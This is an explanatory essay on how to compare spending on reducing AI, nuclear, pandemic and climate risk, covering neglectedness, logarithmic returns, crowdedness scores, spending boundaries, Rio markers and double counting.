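# Comparing Spending on AI Risk with Spending on Nuclear, Biological and Climate Risk

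## Why existing spending matters when risks are compared

Governments, companies and charitable donors spend very unequal amounts on reducing the risks from advanced artificial intelligence, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change, each of which could cause global harm. Advisers to donors and to graduates choosing a career often treat a small existing budget as a reason to favour a cause. When little work has been done on a problem, the cheapest and most effective steps have probably not been taken yet.

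Three organisations publicly reason this way. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, ranks world problems by how much good an additional person could do by working on each. Coefficient Giving, a funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, chooses causes for its grants by their importance, neglectedness and tractability, as its *Strategic Cause Selection* explains. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, appeals to donors in its *Global Catastrophic Risks Program* by pointing out how little philanthropic money reaches the fields it supports.

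### The four risks

People worry mostly about AI systems more capable than today's. Humans might lose control of such systems, or a dictator might use them to entrench power, and 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)* adds misuse by people who want to build weapons. Some researchers try to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend (alignment) and to keep them in check when they don't (control). Others test models for dangerous abilities, write policy, or run exercises that prepare officials for a crisis.

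Nuclear risk is the risk that states use nuclear weapons, especially in a war between great powers. Arms-control negotiators try to shrink the stockpiles. Founders Pledge funds backchannel talks between current and former officials of rival powers, and has studied "right-of-boom" measures, which limit the damage after a first weapon has exploded. 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our list of the world’s most pressing problems* (2025) treats nuclear weapons as part of the wider problem of great power conflict, and counting the money for that wider problem would give a larger total.

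Biological risk covers pandemics that start naturally, through a laboratory escape or through a deliberate release. The worst cases involve engineered pathogens that could infect most of the world before anyone fell ill. Work to reduce the risk includes sequencing waste water to detect new pathogens early, stockpiling protective equipment, sterilising indoor air with ultraviolet light and speeding up vaccines.

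Climate change is already under way. 80,000 Hours interprets the latest assessment by the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change to mean that 2–3°C of warming is most likely, with floods, famines, fires and droughts that hit the poorest people hardest. The remedies are to cut emissions, largely by replacing fossil fuels, and to adapt to the warming that still occurs.

### Scale, solvability and neglectedness

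A donor choosing among these four wants to know how much good one more dollar would do in each. Hardly anyone can estimate that directly. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* splits the quantity into three parts, which multiply back to the thing the donor wants:

good done / extra dollar = (good done / % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved / % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources / extra dollar)

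The value of extra spending on a problem depends on its scale, solvability and neglectedness. Scale is how much good would come from solving the whole problem, as defined. Solvability is the fraction of the problem that a given percentage increase in resources would be expected to solve; 80,000 Hours asks about a doubling. Neglectedness is how few resources already go to the problem. If the world spends R dollars a year on it, one more dollar raises the total by a fraction 1/R, so the neglectedness term is large when R is small. Multiplying the three terms cancels the percentages and gives the expected good done per extra dollar.

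The three parts multiply, so a problem that is ten times as large, or that receives a tenth of the money, offers ten times as much good per dollar if the other two parts stay the same. Estimates of scale and solvability depend mostly on judgement, but researchers can, in principle, add up spending from budgets and grant records. This helps explain why spending carries so much weight in arguments about priorities.

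Existing spending may also deserve that weight because problems differ less in solvability than in funding. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, a 2022 forum post, argues that solvability varies by a factor of only about 100 among the problems people seriously consider. If one doubling of resources would solve 10% of a given problem, a problem ten times more solvable would be completely solved by one doubling, and such problems are rare. A problem ten times less solvable would need ten doublings, or roughly a thousand times its present resources, to reach the same 10%. The post claims that most things that are possible at all are easier than that. This argument relies heavily on intuition about what a thousandfold increase could achieve, and it fails for problems that nobody knows how to attack, such as teleportation, the post's own example. But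 budgets differ by far more than a factor of 100, so if the argument is even roughly right, spending will often determine how problems rank, and errors in estimating it will directly affect the ranking.

### Logarithmic returns

An extra dollar should do less where more money has already been spent, because people tend to take the best opportunities first. The usual way to quantify this is to assume logarithmic returns, meaning that each doubling of spending produces the same benefit.

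Two equally bad problems might receive $10 million and $1 billion a year. If doubling either budget would solve a tenth of the problem, that tenth would cost $10 million for the first problem and $1 billion for the second. An extra dollar would therefore do about 100 times as much good if spent on the first. If the good done by annual spending R is a·ln(R), where a is a constant, the value of the next dollar is a/R.

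The same arithmetic applies to real figures from Coefficient Giving. Cancer causes roughly eight times as many deaths as tuberculosis and receives about 100 times as much research funding, over $80 billion a year against $800 million. With equal solvability and logarithmic returns, the next research dollar would prevent about twelve times as many deaths if it went to tuberculosis rather than cancer (100 divided by 8). The two totals can be divided this way because both count only research money.

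Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing for the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research group at Oxford, gave two arguments for the logarithmic shape. One concerns a single problem, such as building an economical fusion reactor, whose difficulty nobody knows to within a factor of ten. A sensible forecaster would then spread the probability about evenly over the orders of magnitude, so that the solution is about as likely to require $1 billion to $2 billion as $2 billion to $4 billion. Each doubling of total spending therefore adds about the same chance of success.

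The other argument applies to a field of separate problems that vary widely in difficulty, where the hard ones are worth no more on average than the easy ones. Suppose people solve the easiest problems first, and each order of magnitude of difficulty contains about the same number of problems. Then each new batch costs ten times as much to solve as the last and yields roughly the same benefit. Cotton-Barratt expects this pattern to fail near the beginning and end of a field, and where one discovery is worth far more than all the others.

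The rule's failure at the beginning of a field is a problem because the most neglected causes are at that stage. A comment under the 2022 post on tractability calls logarithmic returns "essentially an ignorance prior", something to assume until one knows better, and gives the COVID-19 vaccine as a case where people did know better. Raising spending from $1 million to $2 million would have achieved almost nothing, because neither sum could pay for distributing doses to billions of people, but raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion would have made a real difference.

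Returns may also fall more slowly than the logarithm implies. In a more general model, the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to spending raised to some power η, and the logarithmic curve is the case where η = 1. *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, another forum post, reports that Open Philanthropy treats the returns to grantmaking as logarithmic by default but used η = 0.375 when it modelled the returns of GiveWell, a charity evaluator. At that value, a hundredfold gap in spending makes the extra dollar only about 5.6 times as good. A model of one evaluator's grants is weak evidence about AI safety or climate change, but it illustrates how much the "100 times" depends on the assumed curve.

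Comparisons of spending also depend on which years are counted. 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* contrasts malaria nets, which last about two years, with a malaria vaccine, which has to be invented only once. The relevant total is recent spending for nets, but all past spending on the search for the vaccine. Cotton-Barratt shows that annual spending can stand in for the historical total if it has grown at a steady rate. By Cotton-Barratt's formula, a field growing at 5% a year has spent about 21 times its current annual budget to date, and a field growing at 50% only three times. Two fields with equal budgets today may therefore differ sevenfold in how much past work they have to build on. This matters when comparing a nuclear movement that dates from the 1950s with the much younger effort on AI.

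Low spending on a problem suggests that extra money would do more good there only if other people have neglected it for bad reasons. 80,000 Hours makes this qualification and thinks bad reasons are common, one being that society undervalues future generations. Coefficient Giving tries to move money among its own causes until the last dollar does about equal good in each. If it succeeded, the next dollar would do about as much good in its causes with large budgets as in those with small ones.

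### The crowdedness scale

Because budgets differ by factors of thousands, 80,000 Hours converts them to a logarithmic score called crowdedness. Despite the name, a high score means that a problem is uncrowded.

| Annual spending aimed at the problem | Score |
|---|---|
| $100,000 or less | 12 |
| $1 million | 10 |
| $10 million | 8 |
| $100 million | 6 |
| $1 billion | 4 |
| $10 billion | 2 |
| $100 billion | 0 |

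Every factor of ten in spending moves the score by two points, so for any total above $100,000:

score = 12 − 2·log10(annual spending / $100,000)

A problem that receives $250 million a year scores 12 − 2·log10(2,500), or about 5.2. Doubling the spending lowers the score by about 0.6. The worked example on the page gives $10 billion a score of 4, but according to the table it should be 2. The table also has columns for full-time staff and active supporters, and the rule is to use whichever column gives the lowest score. 80,000 Hours is also reluctant to score any problem as almost untouched, so it assumes at least $1 million of existing spending unless a thorough search has found less.

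80,000 Hours scores scale, neglectedness and solvability logarithmically, so adding the three scores is equivalent to multiplying the three factors. It is reasonably confident in a ranking when the totals differ by four points or more, which corresponds to a factor of at least 100, and considers a difference of three or less a close call.

### Totals that follow different rules

A margin for error of a factor of 100 is smaller than the gap between two defensible totals for spending on climate change. 80,000 Hours gives $6–10 billion a year for philanthropic spending and about $1.6 trillion for all climate finance, which includes public and private investment in cutting emissions or adapting to warming. Climate change scores about 2.2 if the formula uses $8 billion, but −2.4 if it uses $1.6 trillion, which is below the range of the table. The score falls by 4.6 points even though the world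 is doing the same amount about climate change in both cases.

The totals for the four causes come from different compilers. Climate finance has specialist trackers such as the Climate Policy Initiative, whose totals take in commercial investment, while a total for AI safety may be little more than the grants of a few foundations added together. If one compiler captures a share *a* of the relevant money and the other captures a share *b*, then

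published ratio = true ratio × (a / b)

If two causes each receive $5 billion a year, counted by the same rule, but one compiler finds all of the first cause's funding and another finds only the 2% of the second's that comes from foundations, the published figures will show a fiftyfold difference in neglect that does not exist. *ITN 201*, a 2025 post on the pitfalls of these estimates, warns against comparing causes by "slices" of spending that represent one cause better than the other.

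The organisations that compare these risks also differ in whose spending they count. The 80,000 Hours scale includes direct spending from any source. Coefficient Giving says it considers attention from donors, businesses and governments, but its main example, lead poisoning, counts only philanthropic money ($10–15 million a year before it launched a fund). An older Open Philanthropy text emphasised "other major philanthropists". Counting only philanthropic spending may suit a foundation looking for gaps left by other foundations, but the resulting figure is not comparable with one that includes governments and private investors.

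### Three spending boundaries

A spending boundary is the rule for which payers, purposes, activities, kinds of money and years to include in a total. Three boundaries, from narrow to wide, are enough to sort most published figures.

**Philanthropic spending** consists of grants and donations made to reduce the risk. **Main-purpose spending** is all money that donors, governments or companies spend mainly to reduce the risk. **Contributing spending** is all money that lowers the risk to some degree, whatever its purpose.

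| | Philanthropic | Added by main-purpose | Added by contributing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | A foundation's grant for alignment research | A government institute that tests models for dangerous abilities | A company's work on reliability, done mainly to sell its product |
| Nuclear | A donation to backchannel talks | A state programme to secure weapons material | General diplomacy that also eases tension between nuclear powers |
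| Biological | A grant for better protective equipment | A public stockpile for severe pandemics | Routine disease surveillance |
| Climate | A grant to a clean-energy advocacy group | A public subsidy for cutting emissions | A solar farm built because it is the cheapest source of power |

Each wider boundary includes everything in the narrower ones, so a total can only grow as the boundary widens, but the amount of growth varies greatly. Investors and households buy a great deal of clean energy equipment for ordinary commercial reasons, and the widest boundary counts all of it in the climate total. Private talks between retired officials have no commercial market that could be counted in the same way.

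## Deciding what to count before collecting figures

The safest way to apply the same spending boundary to all four causes is to decide which payers, purposes, activities, kinds of money, years and countries to count before searching for totals. Mismatches multiply, so three that each double the same cause's total create an eightfold gap, or 1.8 points on the crowdedness scale.

### Payers

The reason to count every payer is that anybody's money can use up the cheap opportunities to reduce risk. Once a health ministry has stockpiled masks, a foundation has less reason to buy them. The case for a narrower count is mostly practical. Many foundations publish their grants, while companies and armed forces often keep their safety spending private, so a total for all payers is partly guesswork.

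Even governments that report to the same body disagree about whose money to include. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which compiles rich countries' aid statistics, asked donors how they calculate the climate finance they report to the UN, and 30 replied. According to the OECD's *Results of the survey on the coefficients applied* (2024), 20 of them count, or will probably count, private investment that their public money has attracted. Seven count export credits, the state-backed loans and guarantees that help foreign customers buy a country's goods. A researcher who includes the attracted private investment in the climate total, but not in the others, makes the other causes look more neglected than they are.

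### Purposes

There are good reasons to count only spending whose main purpose is to reduce a risk. It is easier to list than spending that helps incidentally, and it probably reduces the risk more per dollar. But incidental work also uses up opportunities to reduce the risk, and leaving it out distorts estimates most for small fields.

Suppose one cause receives $10 million a year in deliberate spending and another receives $10 billion, or 1,000 times as much. If incidental spending adds $90 million to the smaller cause and $10 billion to the larger one, the ratio falls to 200. Both ratios are consistent, but the first compares only deliberate spending and the second includes incidental spending. If the researcher includes incidental spending for the larger cause alone, the ratio rises to 2,000, which is meaningless because the two totals count different things.

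### Activities

People who agree on a purpose can still disagree about what serves it. *Climate mitigation and climate adaptation expenditure* (Hass, 2025), a draft for UN statisticians, describes such a dispute over public transport. Some would count all of it as spending on cutting emissions, some only the electrified part, and some only the vehicles that run on emission-free power.

Lists of adaptation measures can be even broader. A draft list by the International Monetary Fund, which Hass reproduces, includes mosquito nets, vaccines, disease monitoring, and heating and cooling systems. Using this list means counting measures that soften harm as well as those that prevent it. On the same basis, the nuclear total would include fallout shelters and the biological total would include emergency hospital care. Counting only prevention gives a shorter and cleaner list, but it leaves out work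 that could save many lives.

Mismatches also arise when counts include different types of work. A count of AI safety that covers only technical research isn't comparable with a nuclear count that includes diplomacy and advocacy. Hass recommends that every list of activities give the reason for each entry, which makes these mismatches much easier to spot.

### Grants, budgets, investment and loans

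Climate totals include a great deal of lending and investment made for a return. A bank that lends $10 million for a wind farm expects repayment with interest, and the wind farm's owners expect a profit, whereas a foundation that gives $10 million to a laboratory never gets the money back.

Whether to count loans at face value depends on what the total should measure. If it should measure work already done, the wind farm loan counts in full, because it paid for $10 million of towers and cables. Only the subsidy counts if the total should measure how much anyone gave up. A public bank that lends $10 million for one year at 2%, when a commercial bank would charge 5%, gives up about $300,000. Face value suits neglectedness better, because neglectedness is mainly about the work done. But the two figures in this example differ by a factor of 33, so a table that mixes the two methods can't be used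 to compare spending.

Capital spending also varies widely from year to year. A new laboratory may cost $60 million in the year it is built and then be used for decades, whereas a research team costs roughly the same every year. A single year's figures therefore exaggerate the effort in a field that has just built new facilities, and an average over several years is better. Resales don't belong in any total, because an investor who buys a finished wind farm from another investor adds no new capacity.

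### Years, pledges and payments

A funder that promises $50 million over five years can report $50 million now or $10 million a year. Pledges show where a field is heading and often become public first, while payments better reflect the resources already going to a problem. Donor governments differ in which they report. In the OECD survey, 12 reported payments, six reported commitments, seven used another basis, usually a mixture, and five didn't say. Counting pledges for a young field and payments for an old one could make the young field look five times as well funded as it is.

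The figures also have to cover the same year. In a field that grows by 50% a year, a figure from two years ago is less than half of today's spending, and adjusting for inflation won't correct for that growth.

Figures from a single compiler aren't always comparable over time either. CLIC's *Landscape of Climate Finance for Agrifood Systems 2025* (2025), published by a coalition of investors, puts climate finance for farming, forestry and food at $28.5 billion in 2019/20 and $94.9 billion in 2021/22. Between the two counts, the compilers added data sources, including a large set of green bonds, and searched project descriptions for more keywords. The totals for money they could track the same way both times are $21.8 billion and $57.0 billion. That growth is still large, about 2.6-fold rather than 3.3-fold, but nearly half of the apparent increase came from money they could not compare across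 the two periods.

### Countries

All four risks cross borders, so the ideal comparison would use worldwide spending. Researchers use narrower totals because a few countries' budgets are easy to find and read. Comparing American biosecurity programmes with worldwide clean energy investment leaves out every other government's biosecurity spending. When figures for one risk exist for only one country, comparing all four risks within that country is better than guessing what the rest of the world spends on that one.

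Aid statistics cover money that goes to developing countries and omit what rich countries spend at home, so they can include an electric bus that Germany finances in Nairobi but not one in Berlin. A researcher who combines aid records with national budgets also has to decide whether to assign money to the country that provides it or the country where it is spent. Doing both would count German aid to Kenya twice. Exchange rates matter too, since the same budget can hire more researchers in India than in Switzerland.

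### How official statistics treat mixed purposes

Statisticians have long had to classify spending that serves several purposes. The United Nations' *System of Environmental-Economic Accounting (SEEA) Central Framework*, the international standard for environmental accounts, classifies transactions by purpose. An activity qualifies if its main purpose is to reduce pressure on the environment or to use natural resources more efficiently. Compilers count qualifying expenses in full and leave out all others.

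De la Fuente and Pizarro (2025), who are both working on the standard's next edition, find errors in both directions in *Primary and secondary purpose*. The rule counts all of an expense that may be only partly environmental, but none of an expense that is environmental only as a side benefit. Europe's environmental sector comes to only 1–2% of GDP under the rule, which also seems too low to them given how much policymakers care about the subject. That argument is weak, since policymakers may care a great deal about the environment and still spend little on it.

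De la Fuente and Pizarro's worked example is more persuasive. It has six expenses of 10 units each, four of them with a mainly environmental purpose. The main-purpose rule gives 40. Adding the side purposes of the other two at full cost gives 70, which is more than the 60 units actually spent, because one of those expenses has two side purposes and is counted twice. Dividing each expense among its purposes gives 60. They prefer to divide expenses where the data allow it, but they admit that such data rarely exist outside government budgets and that the shares for any single item are somewhat arbitrary.

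Purpose is hard to observe, so under the de la Fuente and Pizarro draft, compilers should look first at what an activity technically does. They should use its proven effects only as a last resort, since effects appear late and vary from case to case. In practice, compilers work from agreed lists. In ordinary government accounts, if a programme serves two purposes, such as promoting sport to improve health, and no physical measure exists for splitting the cost, accountants assign all of it to the main function. If the main function is unclear, they look at which ministry pays.

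Governments report public research budgets by socio-economic objective, under headings such as health, energy, environment and defence. There is no heading for engineered pandemics or for loss of control over AI, so anyone counting that work has to look for individual projects inside much larger categories. Vaccine research might fall under health or defence, depending on its stated aim.

Classifications also differ on whether research is a separate category. The OECD's aid database puts environmental research under environment rather than education, while the UN's new classification of environmental purposes gives research its own division. Adding up the UN classification's climate and energy divisions therefore leaves out climate and energy research.

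### The Rio markers

Aid donors grade the environmental aims of the projects they report to the OECD, using "Rio markers" named after the environmental treaties agreed in Rio de Janeiro. *Reporting Rio markers and Environmental-related development finance* (OECD, 2026) defines the grades. A climate objective is "principal" if the donor would not have funded the project without it. It is "significant" if the project has other main aims but the donor designed or adjusted it to help with the climate as well. A project with no real climate objective scores zero, and one that nobody has assessed stays blank. The distinction between zero and blank is worth copying, because a missing figure is not evidence of zero spending.

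The grade depends on aims written down in advance, not on results. A programme that helps clinics treat mosquito-borne disease can receive the adaptation marker only if its designers were responding to a warmer climate. Adding a green roof to a school during a refit is too minor to count.

The markers apply to a project's full value, and the OECD calls them descriptive rather than strictly quantitative, but most donors use them to calculate the sums they report to the UN climate convention. Nearly all donors with a fixed percentage count 100% of a "principal" project, though Switzerland counts 85%. The percentages for a "significant" project vary widely. If $100 million goes to a project that has cutting emissions as a "significant" objective, Finland would most often report $10 million, Canada $30 million, the European Union $40 million and Japan $50 million. Czechia, Iceland, Poland and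 Slovenia would report all $100 million.

Donors may over-report their climate spending. They grade their own projects, and rich countries have a motive to grade generously because they have promised large sums of climate finance. OECD staff send back entries whose title and description show no clear environmental link, but that check can't establish how much of a relevant project concerns the climate.

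The OECD survey contains some evidence that the usual fixed percentages are too high. The Netherlands normally counts 40% of a "significant" project, but it counted between 1% and 27% when it assessed a few larger programmes individually. France's development agency, which assesses each project separately, most often arrives at 22% or 23% for this grade. Neither case is a fair sample, because the Dutch reviewed only a small selection and the French agency gives the grade only to projects with a climate share below 50%. Even so, a researcher who applies 40% to every "significant" project should suspect that the total is too large.

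### Four ways to assign a mixed expense

Suppose a city needs a new bus. A diesel model costs $350,000 and an electric one $500,000. The city buys the electric bus, mainly to carry passengers but partly to cut emissions. It also builds a hospital for $50 million, with isolation wards that would help in a severe pandemic. Without those wards the hospital would have cost $46 million.

| Rule | Electric bus, counted for climate | Hospital, counted for biological risk |
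|---|---|---|
| All of it | $500,000 | $50 million |
| None unless risk reduction is the main purpose | $0 | $0 |
| A fixed share (here 40%) | $200,000 | $20 million |
| Only the extra cost over the ordinary alternative | $150,000 | $4 million |

Counting everything requires no estimates, and it shows how much useful equipment people are buying. It also credits climate policy with $350,000 of transport that the city would have paid for anyway.

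The main-purpose rule avoids that, but its result depends heavily on one judgement. If the city had bought the same bus under a climate plan, a compiler might enter $500,000 instead of nothing.

A fixed share is quick to apply and gives moderate results, which probably explains its popularity. But one percentage can't suit every cause. The extra cost is 30% of the price of the bus, so a fixed share of 40% is tolerable there. For the hospital, the extra cost is only 8%, so the same share overstates spending on pandemic protection fivefold.

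Extra cost comes closest to what the city paid to reduce the risk, but measuring it requires a believable alternative for comparison. A forest planted for timber also stores carbon, and nobody can say which part of the planting bill was for the carbon. The extra cost also depends on which costs the researcher includes. Electric buses are usually cheaper to run, and if this one saves $10,000 a year for 12 years, the extra cost falls from $150,000 to $30,000 (ignoring interest). If electric buses become cheaper to buy than diesel ones, the extra cost disappears, although each new bus still cuts emissions. A researcher who saw only the extra-cost figures might conclude that people had lost interest in clean transport.

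UN statisticians also have not settled whether to count full or extra cost. Hass reads the proposed definition of adaptation spending as implying extra cost, but leaves the choice open for other climate spending. Slides from the United Nations (2025) record no agreement on which to use for measures that cut emissions. The United Nations closed its consultation on the drafts in April 2026.

Main-purpose spending requires no choice between full cost and extra cost, because it already excludes the bus and the hospital. For contributing spending, it is best to give both figures wherever prices allow, because the difference shows how much of the total is ordinary purchasing. The same rule has to apply to every cause. Counting the bus in full and the hospital at extra cost would shrink the hospital's contribution by a factor of 12.5 compared with treating both the same way.

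### Counting each dollar once

Money often passes through several organisations before anyone spends it. Suppose a donor gives $10 million to a fund. The fund grants $8 million of it to an institute, spends $1 million on its own staff and keeps $1 million for next year. The institute pays $1 million to a contractor and spends the rest itself. Adding up the donation, the grant and the payment to the contractor gives $19 million, but only $10 million entered the field.

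The remedy is to count at one point in the chain. Counting where money enters the field gives $10 million. Counting where somebody finally spends it on salaries and supplies gives $9 million for this year. Either is fine if the researcher sticks to it. With nothing but a list of grants to work from, the calculation is

total = all payments listed − payments made out of money already on the list

which here is 19 − 8 − 1 = 10.

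The OECD tells donors not to put Rio markers on their general contributions to multilateral institutions, which helps prevent the same money from being counted twice when a development bank lends it. But the OECD also notes that these banks track their climate lending by their own method, so a total that combines donors and banks mixes two definitions.

A researcher can also count a single purchase more than once. If the city pays for its $500,000 bus with a $150,000 national grant, a $200,000 bank loan and $150,000 of its own money, adding the grant, the loan and the purchase price gives $850,000.

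Overlapping purposes cause the same problem. Mangroves store carbon and protect coasts from storms, so they count as both mitigation and adaptation. The OECD calculates climate-related aid by adding the projects marked for each and subtracting those marked for both. If $60 million is marked for mitigation and $50 million for adaptation, with a $20 million overlap, the total is $90 million.

Causes also overlap. The vaccines and disease monitoring on the International Monetary Fund's climate adaptation list also reduce biological risk, and some grants concern both AI and biosecurity. A comparison can count such items under both causes to show how much help each receives, but should count them only once in a combined total.

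### A checklist

These steps apply to each cause, before anyone opens a budget.

1. Choose philanthropic, main-purpose or contributing spending, and use the same boundary for every cause.
2. List the payers it includes. Mark those whose figures are missing as unknown, not as zero.
3. List the activities that count, with a reason for each. Include measures that soften the harm for all causes or for none.
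4. Choose one rule for mixed expenses. Write down the percentage, or the ordinary alternative and its price.
5. State whether loans enter at face value or only at the value of their subsidy. Leave out resales of existing assets.
6. Choose a year, or an average of several years, and express all sums in the same year's prices.
7. Choose pledges or payments.
8. Check whether the compiler changed sources or methods between editions.
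9. Choose the countries, and decide whether money belongs to the place that pays or the place where someone spends it.
10. Choose one point in the funding chain. Subtract regrants, and don't add a grant or loan to the purchase it financed.
11. Before adding categories together, subtract whatever appears in more than one.
12. For every mismatch that remains, estimate the factor by which it could change the ratio between two causes, and multiply these factors together. If the product is larger than the ratio itself, the figures can't show which cause is more neglected.

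## Matching the money counted to the harm counted

A researcher can follow every step of that checklist and still get the comparison wrong by matching each spending total to the wrong harm. A donor needs the ratio of harm to money, so 80,000 Hours advises assessing scale and neglectedness together, using the same definition of the problem for both.

In practice, it is easy to count spending on one set of harms and compare it with a different set. Someone worried about human extinction might compare climate finance, which exceeds a trillion dollars a year, with the small chance that warming wipes out humanity. That comparison leaves out floods, crop failures and heatwaves, although much of the benefit of climate spending comes from reducing them. The same person might then compare grants for technical AI safety research with everything that could go badly wrong with AI, including dictatorship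 and engineered weapons, even though the grants do little to address some of those dangers.

Some invented numbers show how large the error can get. Harm is in arbitrary units.

| | Climate: harm and money | AI: harm and money | AI's advantage in harm per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| All harm, all money | 200 units, $1,000bn | 200 units, $2bn | 500 times |
| Extinction only, money that bears on it | 4 units, $40bn | 80 units, $1bn | 800 times |
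| Mismatched | 4 units, $1,000bn | 200 units, $1bn | 50,000 times |

Both comparisons that match the money counted to the harm counted favour AI by a factor of several hundred. The mismatched comparison adds another factor of 60 to 100, so the error from mismatching can be as large as the 100-fold margin that 80,000 Hours wants before it trusts a ranking.

A donor who cares only about extinction can still use the narrow definition of harm, but should then count spending only to the extent that it reduces extinction risk. A solar farm slightly lowers the chance of extreme warming, so some fraction of its cost belongs in the narrow total, while a sea wall probably doesn't belong there at all. Nobody knows those fractions well, so in practice the $40 billion would be largely guesswork. Counting all the harm and all the money avoids having to estimate them.

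Readers often have to match published spending figures to the right harm themselves. The *Nuclear weapons problem profile* puts the chance of a nuclear war in the next 100 years at 20–50%, but the existential risk (the chance that such a war ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects) at only about 0.01%. It estimates current spending at about $1 billion a year, after a discount for poorly targeted money. The $1 billion matches the 0.01% only if that discount already excludes money for work aimed at wars that civilisation would survive. Otherwise, comparing the two figures makes nuclear risk look less pressing than it is.

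That profile also compares a century of risk with one year of spending. This barely distorts the comparison between causes if they are all treated the same way and their budgets grow at similar rates. But if one budget is about to grow tenfold, today's figure exaggerates how neglected the problem will be over the century. 80,000 Hours has no general solution, but suggests considering the expected change in spending as well as its current level.

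### Why narrow problems look more pressing

In an example from 80,000 Hours, malaria will look more pressing than global health as a whole because it is an especially promising part of global health. A broad problem looks as pressing as the average of its parts, and people who single out one part usually pick a promising one.

A hypothetical cause accounts for 100 units of harm and receives $100 billion a year, or one unit per billion dollars. One part of it accounts for 10 of those units and receives $1 billion of the money. If that part is treated as a separate cause, it has 10 units per billion dollars and looks ten times as pressing as the whole, although the spending hasn't changed.

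The tenfold difference is useful to a donor who can fund that part alone, but it is misleading when that part is compared with the average for a whole other cause, which probably has a promising part too. For example, instead of comparing engineered pandemics with all of climate change, it would be fairer to compare them with a neglected area of climate policy, or to compare all infectious disease with all climate change.

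There is also no natural limit to how narrowly a cause can be defined. Someone could define a cause as helping one household that no charity has ever reached. Existing spending on that cause would be zero and its neglectedness infinite, even though a dollar would do no more good there than in the household next door.

Broad definitions can also make a cause look better than it is, if solvability isn't lowered enough to match. Someone might widen "preventing nuclear war" to "preventing all war for ever", which multiplies the harm by 1,000 but adds hardly any money to the total. The next dollar would still pay for the same arms-control talks, so if those talks do nothing about the added wars, solvability should fall by a factor of 1,000. But under one rule of thumb, explained in the first section, solvability varies by a factor of only about 100. If this person cuts solvability by a factor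 of 100, the cause still looks ten times better than before.

When solvability does change by the right amount, how the problem is defined doesn't affect the result. A commenter on *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* observes that people tend to define problems so that they are mostly unsolved. Hardly anyone thinks of global undernourishment as 90% solved, though fewer than 10% of people are undernourished. Defining a problem more narrowly in this way reduces the good done by each percentage point of progress, but an extra dollar achieves more percentage points, so the good done per dollar stays the same.

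### When the boundary cancels

The spending boundary can cancel in the same way. Let x be the spending base, meaning the annual total inside the boundary, and let f be the fraction of the problem solved. For a risk of extinction, f is the share of the probability removed, because 80,000 Hours scores a 10% chance of solving a whole problem the same as a certain 10% reduction in it. If one more dollar raises f by df/dx, then

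marginal solvability = (change in f) / (proportional change in x) = x · df/dx

neglectedness = 1/x

marginal solvability × neglectedness = df/dx

The base cancels out when solvability is multiplied by neglectedness. If the base is ten times wider, solvability is 10x · df/dx and neglectedness is 1/(10x), so their product is still df/dx. This requires only that the extra dollar buys the same work in both cases.

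For example, an extra $1 million might solve 0.01% of a problem. On a base of $100 million, that is a 1% increase in spending, so solvability is 0.01% divided by 1%, or 0.01. On a base of $1 billion, the same $1 million is a 0.1% increase, so solvability is 0.1. Dividing solvability by the base gives one ten-billionth of the problem per dollar in both cases. On the logarithmic scale, using the wider base lowers the neglectedness score by two points and raises the solvability score by two.

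*Against neglectedness*, a forum essay, treats this cancellation as a defect. It argues that if the middle terms always cancel, the formula is just "good done per dollar", and one could as well multiply and divide by any unrelated quantity. A commenter on the tractability post accepts that the choice of factors is arbitrary but defends these ones because they have intuitive meanings. The essay's algebra is right, and anyone who knew how much good an extra dollar would do wouldn't need to know the size of the existing effort. But people usually have to guess what a percentage increase in that effort would achieve, and they can't do so without knowing its size.

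### Where the cancellation fails

Many arguments about priorities are based on neglectedness alone. Without a solvability term to compensate, counting ten times as much spending makes the cause look a tenth as neglected.

The cancellation also fails when a researcher changes the base but keeps an old solvability score. 80,000 Hours used to score solvability qualitatively. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* explains that it later tied the score to a doubling of resources. Since then, a solvability score has been meaningful only in relation to the budget that is supposed to double.

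Suppose a field receives $10 million a year, and doubling that would solve 1% of the problem. It scores 8 for neglectedness and 4 for solvability. Another compiler includes related government programmes and arrives at $1 billion, which scores 4 for neglectedness. If the solvability score stays at 4, the problem's total score falls by four points, a factor of 100, even though the work being done is the same.

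Correcting the solvability score is harder than the algebra suggests, because a doubling is a large change in spending. To cancel the change of base exactly, solvability would have to rise 100-fold, so that doubling the $1 billion solved the entire problem. But if the government programmes contribute nothing and returns are logarithmic, spending that extra $1 billion on the original $10 million field amounts to about 6.7 doublings, which at 1% each would solve only 6.7% of the problem. A safer method is to estimate what the same small sum, perhaps $100,000, would achieve under either base, and calculate solvability from that.

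Some people leave solvability out because they believe it differs little between problems. This holds solvability fixed while the other factor still changes with the choice of which spending to count, so the two changes no longer cancel. Leaving solvability out works only if the total measures all the useful effort so far, regardless of who made it or why.

### Direct and indirect effort

80,000 Hours distinguishes direct effort, which is work by groups that consciously focus on a problem, from indirect effort, which is work that helps unintentionally, by groups pursuing their own interests or working on something adjacent. For example, few institutes study how to prevent the causes of ageing, but 80,000 Hours thinks most of the progress has probably come from biomedical researchers who answer related questions and develop better methods. In the terms used here, direct effort roughly corresponds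 to main-purpose spending, and contributing spending also includes indirect effort.

Indirect effort is hard to measure and its usefulness even harder to judge, so 80,000 Hours usually scores only direct effort and adjusts for indirect effort when it scores solvability. If most of the useful work happens indirectly, other groups will already have tried many of the promising approaches, and more direct effort will solve less of the problem. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium* similarly argues that funding work close to what AI companies have reason to do anyway may not achieve much.

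The alternative, which 80,000 Hours also accepts, is to weight each kind of effort by how much it helps. Let direct effort D be $0.5 billion a year and indirect effort I be $50 billion, and let a dollar of indirect effort do 2% as much as a dollar of direct effort. Then

effective base = D + 0.02 × I = $0.5bn + $1bn = $1.5bn

| Money counted | Total | Crowdedness score | Effect on neglectedness |
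|---|---|---|---|
| Direct only | $0.5bn | 4.6 | Overstated threefold |
| Direct, plus indirect at 2% | $1.5bn | 3.6 | None |
| Everything at full value | $50.5bn | 0.6 | Understated about 34-fold |

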